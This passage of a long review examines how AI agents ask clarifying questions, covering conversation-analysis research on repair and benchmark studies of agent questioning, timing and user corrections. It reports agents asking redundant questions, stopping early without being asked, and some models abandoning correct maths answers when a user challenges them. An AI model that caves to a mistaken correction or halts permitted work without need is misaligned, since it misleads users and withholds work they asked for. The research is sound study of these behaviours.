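| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 10.5% |
| External references | The contents of a linked manual page | 6.5% |

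The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap and an appendix to the paper lists different weights, which put expected behaviour above reproduction steps. Error information plausibly matters most, since an error message often names the file where the program failed, which gives the agent a place to start looking.

The researchers next had GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, write clarifying questions about one incomplete version of each issue. GPT-5 then checked each question against both versions of the issue and labeled it answerable if only the full version contained the answer, unanswerable if neither did, and redundant if the incomplete version already did. An automated comparison of the answerable and unanswerable questions found 60 differences, which the researchers grouped into four traits.

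| Trait of answerable questions | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| They ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| They ask for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| They ask for the smallest useful piece | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
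| They ask for something the user can do or observe | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

A stack trace is the list of function calls a program prints when it fails, and pytest is a program that runs tests. Users can copy a stack trace or pytest's output without understanding it. The questions they can't answer ask for an explanation or a judgement, which is often what they came to the agent for.

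The four traits apply fairly well to other work. For example, "Which months did the last report to Paris cover?" is easier to answer than "How does the company define its reporting periods?", and a user who doesn't know can check the report. But these are only tendencies, as the median difference between the two groups of questions was about 0.1 for each trait, where 0 means no difference.

### Rewarding answerable questions

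Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write better questions. CLARITI reads an issue and asks all its questions at once, before a separate agent starts work on the code. The researchers built it from Qwen3-8B, an open model, which they first trained on 3,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several sets of questions and becomes more likely to produce sets like those with high rewards.

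Rewarding the model whenever the agent solved the issue would have meant running the agent on every set of questions, which would have taken far too much computing. The researchers instead had another language model score each set in four ways:

- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer. If the issue says that the build failed with exit code 1, asking for the exit code lowers this score.
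- Diversity is the share of questions that don't resemble others in the set or in sets the model recently wrote for other issues. This discourages stock questions such as "Can you provide more details?"
- Answerability is the share of questions that the full issue answers.
- Relevance is the average importance of the categories that the questions ask about.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that scores below one half on either of the first two gets no credit for the other two. Without this rule, the model could get a high answerability score by asking about facts already in the issue, since the full issue contains those too. Because each score is a proportion or an average, the model can't raise its reward just by adding questions, and a weak question lowers it.

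The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 of the incomplete issues. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full issue.

| Questions written by | Issues solved | Answerability score | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 1.5 |
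| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 0.341 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 0.390 | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | – | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered three quarters of the success lost by leaving out details. Its lead over GPT-5 was only three issues out of 250, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. The two differed mainly in what they asked about, with 26.4% of CLARITI's questions seeking error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

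When the researchers removed the answerability reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions at all. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's context with useless material. The table only partly supports this explanation. The answerability score fell only slightly, from 0.373 to 0.341, and GPT-5 nano had a lower score but solved 29.6% of the issues. The version before reinforcement learning had a higher score than the finished CLARITI but solved only 24.2%. The reward helped in this experiment, but the share of answerable questions can't be the whole reason.

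By this measure, even CLARITI's questions were answerable only a little over a third of the time. This may be partly because a question counts as answerable only if the full text of the issue contains the answer. A real user could run pytest and send the output even if the original report never included it, but the simulated user couldn't. This definition can also be too generous, because the person who hits a bug may know less than the person who wrote a detailed report about it.

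A simulated user who copies answers from a text also never misremembers, gets tired or picks the nearest option to finish sooner, as some of the product searchers probably did. The models are old by now, and a current agent might reproduce the error itself and not need to ask the user for the message.

### How much to ask at once

When GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions about an issue, the success rate levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. The extra questions may still have been useful, since the issues that prompted many questions may also have been the hardest. CLARITI's results are better evidence that a few good questions can be enough. In one case, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

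The number of questions can be a misleading measure of how hard they are to answer, because one question may contain several requests. If a tool gives each question its own space for an answer, a user can work through them like a form. A single question with four parts is harder. If an agent asks "Should the report cover July to September and use euros?", a "no" could apply to the months, the currency or both. A user may also answer the easy part and forget the rest.

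One of the issues in the CLARITI study concerns Sphinx, a program that turns plain text files into documentation. The user had found unwanted spaces in a PDF. In its first question, GPT-5 nano asked for the exact versions of four pieces of software and any custom settings. In its third, it asked for the whole procedure for building the PDF. The judge marked both questions answerable, although answering them would have taken the user some time. The judge's labels also aren't always consistent. It marked GPT-5 nano's request for a short example redundant, but marked a similar request by CLARITI answerable.

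The judge marked GPT-5's third question unanswerable. In it, GPT-5 asked for a minimal project with its configuration file, and for part of the intermediate file that Sphinx generates before producing the PDF. GPT-5 also asked whether the spaces in that file were explicit or "TeX glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts between words. Someone who has only looked at the PDF is unlikely to know which kind of space the file contains, and may not know that the file exists.

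A better question would be "Could you paste one sentence from your text file that has the extra spaces in the PDF?" The user can see which sentences are affected and copy one in a few seconds. The agent can then build a PDF from that sentence in a separate small project and look for the glue there.

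## When to ask

Even a good clarifying question is less useful when it comes late. If an agent asks which quarter the user means after writing the whole report, the user can answer just as easily, but the answer saves much less work than it would have before the agent started. In conversation, people usually ask for clarification sooner.

### Early and late repair in conversation

Speakers have the first chance to fix a problem. Listeners who notice one nearly always raise it in the next turn, as when someone asks "Who?" after hearing a mention of Sibbie's sister. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes what happens when nobody catches the problem that early.

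A listener who misunderstands without noticing responds to what they think the speaker meant, and the response may reveal the mistake. At a civil defence headquarters, Annie asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. He begins pointing out shelters, and she tells him she means the roads. "Oh!" he says, and after eight seconds of silence he starts again with the roads. Schegloff calls her correction third position repair, because it comes after the original remark and the response. Sometimes the listener notices the mistake a turn later, in fourth position. Marty asks Loes, a receptionist, whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. When he asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one."

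A repair in the next turn only delays the response. A later repair also cancels a response already given, so that the listener can respond to the original remark again. For Zebrach, this took only a few words. According to Schegloff, conversation has no regular place for catching a misunderstanding after fourth position. Somebody may notice it when the subject comes up again, but the subject may never come up. Ekberg's *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space* examines a rare case in which people did return to a problem after that point. They dealt with it through an explanation, which did not set up a new response.

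If an agent asks which quarter the user means before it starts the report, the only harm is a delay. If it sends a finished draft and the user replies, "No, I meant the fiscal quarter", it has to redo every table. Once Paris has set a budget from the wrong figures, the agent can explain the mistake but can't undo the budget.

People usually pause before asking, though. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed 169 repairs in English conversation. Listeners most often began a repair after about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for answers to yes/no questions. Some listeners seem to use the extra time to work out what they heard. For example, Alex asks Rob whether he bought some lemonade earlier. After nearly a second, Rob says "Buy some what", then supplies "lemonade" himself before Alex can reply. The pause also gives the speaker a chance to help. In a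 game of Monopoly, Rick tells Luke that he has "the thing" Rick needs. Luke searches his cards without answering, so Rick adds "Over there", and then "The reds."

For an agent, a quick look through the files can serve the same purpose as Rob's pause.

### What an answer is worth later on

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much missing information helps agents at different points in a task. They expected its value to fall as the agent does more work that depends on it, which they call commitment:

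VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here VOI(t) is the value of information that arrives at time t, VOI(0) is its value at the start, and C(t) is the commitment, the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Suppose the agent has taken 12 actions, four to read the style guide and eight to compile figures for the calendar quarter. The commitment is 8/12, or two thirds, so an answer worth 12 minutes at the start is now worth at most four minutes.

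The inequality is more useful for intuition than for calculation. Gulati and colleagues argue for how fast commitment should grow but don't measure it. They also assume that an agent can't undo committed actions, although it can often rewrite a file. And because C(t) is a fraction of only the actions so far, it can reach 1 immediately. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the user wants a written report or a spreadsheet, and its first action is to open a text document. That action depends on the answer, so C(t) is already 1. Under the inequality, the answer then has no value, even if 30 actions remain. Dividing by the number of actions in the whole task would avoid this problem.

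The researchers classified information as goal, input, constraint or context. They expected information about goals and context to lose value quickly as the agent works, because almost everything the agent does depends on it. They expected inputs to lose value more slowly, since agents can often find them without help. A constraint that arrives late might even do harm by conflicting with finished work.

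To test this, the researchers removed details from 84 tasks: 36 short tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, 30 office tasks from TheAgentCompany and 18 code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, a program inserted the missing detail as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format", at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run. The researchers calculated these points from the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. They also ran each task in two other conditions, one with full instructions from the start and one in which the detail was never supplied.

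The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2. Each had three attempts under each condition, for 6,048 runs in all. A case is one model working on one task, and the score is the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
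|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

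On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was almost as good as full instructions if it came early, but most of the benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further information, the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. Models that learned early that the user wanted CSV, a simple table format, produced it from the start. When they learned this halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when they learned it at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

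Information about inputs lost value more slowly, though it also started with less. In one request, the user mentioned "the customer database" without saying which table held the customer records. The agents found the right table by listing the tables and checking their columns, so they needed the user's answer less.

Gulati and colleagues draw stronger conclusions in their abstract than these results support. They write that information about goals loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, but it still had about a quarter of its earlier benefit at 30% on MCP-Atlas and more than half even at 90% on SWE-Bench Pro. They also write that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking, but on SWE-Bench Pro, agents always did better with late information about goals, inputs or constraints than without it. For example, they scored 0.68 when a constraint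 arrived at 90% and 0.56 without it. The clearest example of harm is input information at 90% on MCP-Atlas, where the difference is about two cases out of 28.

Many of the differences are small. When the models received the missing goal 10%, 30% and 50% of the way through MCP-Atlas runs, they succeeded 14, nine and eight times out of 18. Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only from supplying goals and constraints whose absence would make the task fail, and only up to 30% of the run. Some SWE-Bench Pro results are also implausible. For example, models scored higher when they received missing input information at 10% of the run than when they had full instructions from the start. The researchers attribute these results to chance, and suggest that a separate message may also be easier to notice than the same detail in a long request. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence,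 because the models mostly failed its tasks even with full instructions.

The models date from late 2025 and are far behind current ones, which may find more information without help and recover better from a late correction. The general pattern is still plausible, because agents also wasted more work when information came late. On SWE-Bench Pro, they took an average of 0.7 unnecessary actions before a message at 10% and 10.4 before one at 90%. Gulati and colleagues count an action as unnecessary if it doesn't appear in the run with full instructions, so some of these may have been useful exploration.

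### When models chose to ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three of the models a tool for asking the user questions and ran 100 sessions with each on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for asking about a missing goal.

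The models decided when to ask, but their instructions told them that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the tool to ask for it. This makes Gemini's silence more striking. GPT-5.2 asked in half of the sessions. That isn't obviously too much, since every task had something missing, though the researchers call the model an "over-clarifier". Some of its questions were good, such as whether to use the first quarter of the 2025 fiscal year or of the calendar year.

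Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although Claude asked clarifying questions less often and later. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may have mattered more than the number, but the models also differ in many other ways.

### Gaps that appear during the work

If early answers are worth most, an agent could ask everything before it starts, but some of those questions might be unnecessary. *CONTRA* (2026), which describes a method for choosing questions about code, argues for settling assumptions before further work builds on the code. It also describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, as asking many unnecessary questions.

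Suppose an agent preparing a quarterly report thinks of eight questions before opening any files, and it could find the answers to six of them in last quarter's report and the style guide. If each question takes the user 2 minutes to answer, asking all eight takes 16 minutes and wastes 12. The agent also can't ask which version of the September sales file to use, because it doesn't yet know there are two.

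Users don't always know exactly what they want at the start. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully in advance and mostly refined their requests as they went. For example, a developer may not have an opinion about an error message until they see it.

An agent can balance these considerations by reading first and asking just before the first substantial action that depends on the answer. Reading a file usually doesn't commit the agent to anything, but once it writes a table of figures, it has committed to a set of months. On TheAgentCompany, agents had wasted no actions by the 10% point, because they had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the missing detail was. For the quarterly report, the agent would ask which months to cover after looking at earlier reports and before adding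 up any sales.

Questions about goals often need to come earlier, because the goal also determines what the agent should read. If the agent doesn't know whether Paris wants a record of past sales or a basis for next year's budget, it may spend an hour on the wrong files.

### Interrupting the user

A question asked at the best moment for the agent may come at a bad moment for the user. For an experiment in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey interrupted 16 students who were editing documents, summarising videos or searching the web. A paragraph of news filled the screen, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing. Some interruptions came between two parts of the task, for instance just after the student corrected a spelling mistake. Others came in the middle of a part, while the student was typing or watching a video.

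Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when the interruption came in the middle, and they also felt more frustration and time pressure. The timing did not measurably change how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, although the program recorded times only to the nearest second.

An agent's question is usually about work the user has asked for, but *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that interruptions related to a task were no less disruptive than unrelated ones. In the experiment, 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering email. Every two minutes a "supervisor" contacted them with a question by telephone or instant message. In one condition the questions were about personnel, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and in another they were about unrelated matters, such as how many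 hot dogs to order for a party.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails, excluding interruptions (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People who were interrupted finished their emails faster than people who weren't, and made no more mistakes. Mark and colleagues think the interrupted people worked faster to make up for the time they expected to lose, which took more effort and caused more stress. Counting only the user's minutes would therefore underestimate the burden of asking.

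Both experiments interrupted people more disruptively than a well-designed agent would. People had to respond immediately, and few agents would ask something every two minutes. A user can finish a paragraph before answering a written question, but an agent that waits for the answer loses that time, and it usually can't see what the user is doing. The minute or so after the request is often a good time to ask for both of them, since the user is probably still at the screen and thinking about the report. That gives the agent time to look briefly through the files first, but not to read for an hour.

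### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of field data, covering the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

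Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clearly about the original request. An agent usually has to do some work before it can compare approaches or know which test result it needs, so it could not have asked many of these questions at the start. But 32% of users' interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, some of which Claude could perhaps have asked for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

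*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford, 2026), however, reports that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification, even though the longest turns last almost an hour. The study covers almost 18,000 sessions shared by open-source developers, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed.

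The two accounts may be compatible, because an agent can ask rarely and still ask more often than users interrupt. The developers in the Stanford data were early adopters and may not be typical. Some of their objections were presumably third position repairs, in which the user saw from the agent's work what it had misunderstood. Others concerned bugs, which no question to the user would have prevented.

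The number of questions an agent asks can also be misleading. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines a project in which a person and several coding agents made low-level programs run faster. In the project's Claude Code sessions, the agent asked 35 multiple-choice questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state or stop. The person mostly wanted it to continue. These questions interrupted the work without clarifying what the person had asked for, but they would count the same as a question about the two quarters.

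### Asking or stating an assumption

An agent that isn't sure can also state what it is assuming and carry on: "I'm using July to September. Tell me if Paris needs the fiscal quarter instead." Like Zebrach pointing at the shelters, this shows the user how the agent has understood the request, but it does so before the agent has done much work.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system with separate tools for asking and telling. The robot uses the first to ask the user a question and wait for the answer, for example when several objects look alike or it needs permission to touch something personal. It uses the second to tell the user something without waiting, such as that a long action is starting. A software agent could use the second kind of tool to state its assumptions.

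Whether stating an assumption and going ahead is better than asking depends on how likely the assumption is to be right and how likely the user is to notice if it's wrong. Suppose the message takes half a minute to read, and a wrong assumption wastes 5 minutes if the user corrects it promptly and 40 if nobody notices it in time. Asking takes 2 minutes, as before, and the user knows the answer.

| Chance the assumption is right | Chance the user notices a mistake | Expected cost of stating it (minutes) | Cost of asking (minutes) |
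|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 90% | 3.1 | 2 |
| 70% | 50% | 7.3 | 2 |

In this example, stating the assumption is better than asking only when the agent is fairly sure and the user is paying attention. It becomes more attractive if waiting for an answer would delay the report. In every row, it is better than guessing silently, which would waste an average of 4 minutes when the agent is 90% sure and 12 minutes when it is 70% sure.

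The agent can make its assumption easier to notice by stating it early and on its own. A user is much more likely to notice "July to September" in a one-line message than in the ninth paragraph of a summary. But a user who doesn't reply hasn't necessarily agreed. They may not have read the message, and even people who notice a misunderstanding sometimes let it pass. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Betty asks whether Ann's husband has gone golfing, and Ann takes the question to be about herself. Instead of correcting her, Betty sympathises with Ann for not being able to go out, then asks about the husband again as if for the first time. Betty could ask again, but a user who lets an agent's mistake pass may not get another chance to correct it.

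Stating an assumption also works only while the agent can still correct a mistake. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most actions can therefore be undone, but undoing a long series of them can still take a lot of work. If the agent is fairly sure of the quarter, it can reasonably state its assumption and draft the report, then ask for confirmation before sending it to Paris.

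An agent should ask for permission even when it can predict the answer, because the user's decision still matters. If the request doesn't say whether the agent may email people outside the company, the agent should ask and wait for a reply. If it instead says it will go ahead unless it hears otherwise, a user who is in a meeting may not see the message in time to object.

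## What happens after the user answers

A clarifying question is useful only if the agent acts on the answer. If the user answers "the fiscal one" and the agent still adds up the calendar quarter, July to September, the question has taken 2 minutes without changing the result.

In conversation, a repair is complete when the participants have settled the problem and returned to what they were doing. In the exchange about Sibbie's sister, this happened when the listener finally said "Oh really?" Schegloff and colleagues distinguish the start of a repair from its outcome, because people can start one without settling anything. In one recording, a speaker wants to tell a story about a man who used to work at a garage, but can't remember his name. He describes the man's job, then mentions that the man's wife ran off with Jim McCann, but the listener still doesn't know who he means. The speaker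 swears quietly and continues the story: "This guy had, a beautiful thirty-two Olds."

That repair failed, but the conversation resumed, presumably because a story about a car makes sense without the owner's name. Likewise, an agent can finish the report without knowing the paper size, but it needs to know the currency.

### When the first reply doesn't settle it

Schegloff describes a call in which a fire dispatcher asks for a house number and the caller replies, "No phone." The dispatcher says, "Sir?" and the caller answers, "No phone at all." The dispatcher then says, "No I mean the uh house number", and the caller gives it. "Sir?" showed that something was wrong but not what, so the caller repeated the answer more firmly.

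People usually become more specific when a first attempt at repair fails. In the comparison of 12 languages, Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that an attempt had a 39% probability of being an open request under ordinary conditions. For a later attempt at the same repair, they estimated that the probability was 17.4% if the previous attempt had been open and 19.9% if it had been restricted.

How often people need a second attempt is less clear. Most research suggests that one is usually enough, but *Multiple Other-Initiations of Repair in Norwegian Sign Language* (Skedsmo, 2020) found that 68% of 112 repair initiations belonged to sequences with more than one. This figure makes long repairs seem more common than they were, because each of those sequences contained at least two initiations. They made up at most about half of all the sequences. The conversations also involved several people,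 and *Extending sequences of other initiated repair* points out that more than one listener may ask about the same remark.

A repair can also continue because the first solution didn't work or because a new problem has come up, and an agent should respond differently in each case. If the user answers "the third" when asked about the quarter, the original problem remains, and the agent should ask which months they mean. If the user says "fiscal, with the restated figures", the reply settles the quarter, and the agent should find out what "restated" refers to rather than ask about the quarter again.

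### Questions that get no reply

Written questions can also go unanswered. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, studied 25 English-language Reddit communities. They took 150 posts from each community in February 2022, along with all the comments below them, for a total of 3,750 discussions and 157,667 posts and comments. Coders marked repair initiations in part of the material, and a small language model trained on their labels classified the rest.

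The program found at least one initiation in 58.48% of the discussions. Of the 26,249 initiations, 44.80% received no reply. The person who wrote the unclear comment replied to only about a third.

Goddard and Gillespie call 44.80% a conservative estimate of how many repairs went uncompleted, since a reply doesn't always solve the problem. But in their hand-coded sample, only 66 of 355 initiations, or about 19%, went uncompleted (the paper also gives the total as 335). They also define repair broadly. One of their examples is "But why can't you?", asked of somebody who has said they can't post a video, which is an ordinary question by the "OK" test described earlier. Initiations made up the highest share of comments, 34%, in a community where people interview celebrities, which also suggests that the program counted many ordinary questions.

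Still, many people on Reddit clearly asked what somebody meant and never got an answer. Over half of the unanswered questions came directly below the original post, whose author may not have returned to read them. An agent's user has more reason to come back, because they want the report. But they might close the laptop without noticing the question, so the agent needs to know what to do if no reply comes. It could draft the report for the calendar quarter and mark it as provisional, but not send it.

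### What nine models did with users' requests and answers

In benchmarks, the user nearly always replies, because a language model plays the part. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), released in October, uses such simulated users to test how well agents that operate a web browser serve different people. In 38 of its 74 tasks, the agent has to find information on live websites, and in the other 36 it has to complete an action on a copy of a real site, such as sending an email or booking a stay.

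The researchers wrote 44 personas, four for each of 11 subject areas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. GPT-5.6-terra played all of them. It received a persona's profile and the original task instructions, then wrote the request as that person might, and it could leave out details or add conditions. For example, an older user who wanted to hire someone asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. The agent could ask up to five questions and saw only the request and the user's answers.

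Nine models attempted each task with the original instructions and with the requests from its four personas, for 3,330 runs in all. On average, they met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the personas' requests. Every model did worse with the personas' requests, with relative drops of 28% to 45%.

Part of this drop reflects the scoring, because Li and colleagues judged all runs against the original instructions, even when the persona had asked for something different. In one task, the instructions named three businesses, but the older persona just asked for a gym nearby. The agent found one and the user was satisfied, but the run failed every requirement. The researchers looked for the main cause in each of the 1,230 persona runs that scored lower than the original instructions:

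| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on what the user had said but still missed a requirement | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements the user had never mentioned | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped early because the user had asked for a draft or review | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early without being asked to | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement the user had mentioned | 2.1% |

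Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is applying what the user said throughout a long series of actions. The table only partly supports this. An agent counted as acting on a requirement even if it had misread the requirement, so the first row combines misunderstandings with mistakes in carrying out the work. Each model also attempted each version of a task only once, and some runs would have scored lower by chance.

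Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned none of the requirements. Not all of the questions about stated requirements were wasted. On action tasks, agents asked something in 78% of the runs in which the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, compared with 16% of the runs in which the user had simply told them to act.

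Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. On information tasks, they met the requirement in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% when the original instructions included the same requirements. On action tasks, they met it in 14 of 20 cases. These results cover only 53 cases, although about 146 questions concerned something the user had omitted.

### Bad questions, bad answers and unused answers

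When an agent asks a clarifying question and then fails, the failure alone doesn't show what to fix. The question may have been poor, the user's answer may have been wrong, or the agent may not have used a good answer.

| Problem | Example from the quarterly report | Evidence from PersonaCUABench |
|---|---|---|
| Bad question | The user wrote "July to September", and the agent asks which quarter they mean | 76% of questions did not concern an omitted requirement, though some were useful confirmations |
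| Bad answer | The user asks for figures from a sales file that doesn't exist | 9% of answers conflicted with the task |
| Unused answer | The user asks for euros, and the agent converts the summary but not the tables | No separate figure |

The agents met 61% of those requirements when their instructions included the details from the start. The 39% they missed gives a rough idea of how much their later work was to blame, so better questions alone would probably not have fixed everything.

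In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instructions, the agent succeeded without asking. The question was reasonable, but the agent was wrong to trust the answers after it could have seen which dates the site offered.

In 78% of their answers, the simulated users also added details that weren't in the task. This is to be expected, because their instructions told them to answer plausibly when the task didn't settle a question, and real users also think of new wishes when asked. Answers that contradicted the task were more damaging. Runs with such an answer scored an average of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked a question.

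Li and colleagues then tested whether more questions would help. They reran GPT-6 Astra on the same opening requests, but required it to ask at least one question before acting.

| Task and request | Runs | Score when free to ask | Score when required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, original instructions | 38 | 0.762 | 0.776 |
| Information, persona's request | 152 | 0.582 | 0.549 |
| Action, original instructions | 36 | 0.583 | 0.472 |
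| Action, persona's request | 144 | 0.278 | 0.285 |

With the personas, the share of runs containing a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the overall score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent's questions didn't bring out the missing details. On information tasks, users had mentioned 75.7% of the requirements by the end of the original runs, and 74.0% by the end of the runs in which the agent had to ask.

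The largest drop came on action tasks with the original instructions, which were already complete. Five runs that had succeeded now failed, and one that had failed now succeeded. In all five failures, the simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the instructions, such as a different year or a request to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent followed the new condition and never submitted anything.

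The experiment is good evidence against making an agent ask every time. It is weaker evidence about questions an agent chooses to ask, because the agent had to ask before doing any work, when it had the least information about which details mattered. An agent that had first looked at the site's calendar would not have needed to ask about the year.

### "No, that's not what I meant"

Sometimes neither side notices a bad answer or a misreading until the agent has produced something. The user then has to make a third-position repair, as the dispatcher did with "No I mean the uh house number".

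Schegloff found that these corrections have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker usually begins with "No". If the listener took the original remark as a complaint and apologised or made an excuse, the speaker next accepts the apology or excuse. The speaker then rejects the misunderstanding ("I don't mean the calendar quarter") and finally gives the intended meaning, often starting with "I mean".

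Any of these parts can be missing. One woman tells her sister on the phone, "I'm not asking you to come down", and doesn't explain what she did mean. A user who writes only "No, that's not what I meant" likewise rejects the agent's interpretation without supplying another. If the agent had considered only two quarters, it can infer that the user wants the other one, but otherwise it has to ask.

An agent also has to work out which earlier remark the correction is about. On a radio phone-in, a student says that suburban teenagers don't usually rob for the sake of the object. Much later, the host mentions a "kid who robs a store", and the student explains that he meant school vandalism, such as broken windows. His correction was about a word he had used more than a page of transcript earlier. Similarly, a user may object to a total in the finished report because of something they wrote in their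 first message.

A correction of this kind calls for a new response to the original remark, so an agent has to do more than apologise and change the sentence the user complained about. If the user corrects the quarter, the agent has to replace the tables, the comparison with last year and the dates in the covering email. It can keep the page layout and the French headings, which don't depend on the quarter.

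The user can make this correction only if they notice the misunderstanding. Schegloff observes that the speaker has to understand the response well enough to see what went wrong.

Users don't always begin a correction with "No". *The Art of Repair in Human-Agent Conversations* examines 21 real chat transcripts from different kinds of work. Users corrected facts and asked for changes in style, but they also gave implicit signals or rephrased their requests. A user who asks "Does Paris close its books in October?" after reading a draft may be pointing out a mistake.

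### Resisting corrections and giving in to them

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) tested how five models from 2024 and 2025 respond when a user questions their answer, using 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows of −6 crayons each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that she has −96.

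After each answer, the researchers continued the conversation in three separate ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it wasn't the answer to any solvable problem. The ranges in the last two columns cover the three challenges and apply to solvable problems, except where noted.

| Model | Solvable problems answered correctly at first | Unsolvable problems handled correctly at first | Correct answers kept after a challenge | Wrong answers corrected after a challenge |
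|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10%* |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 95% | 18% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

*Approximate figure for solvable and unsolvable problems together.

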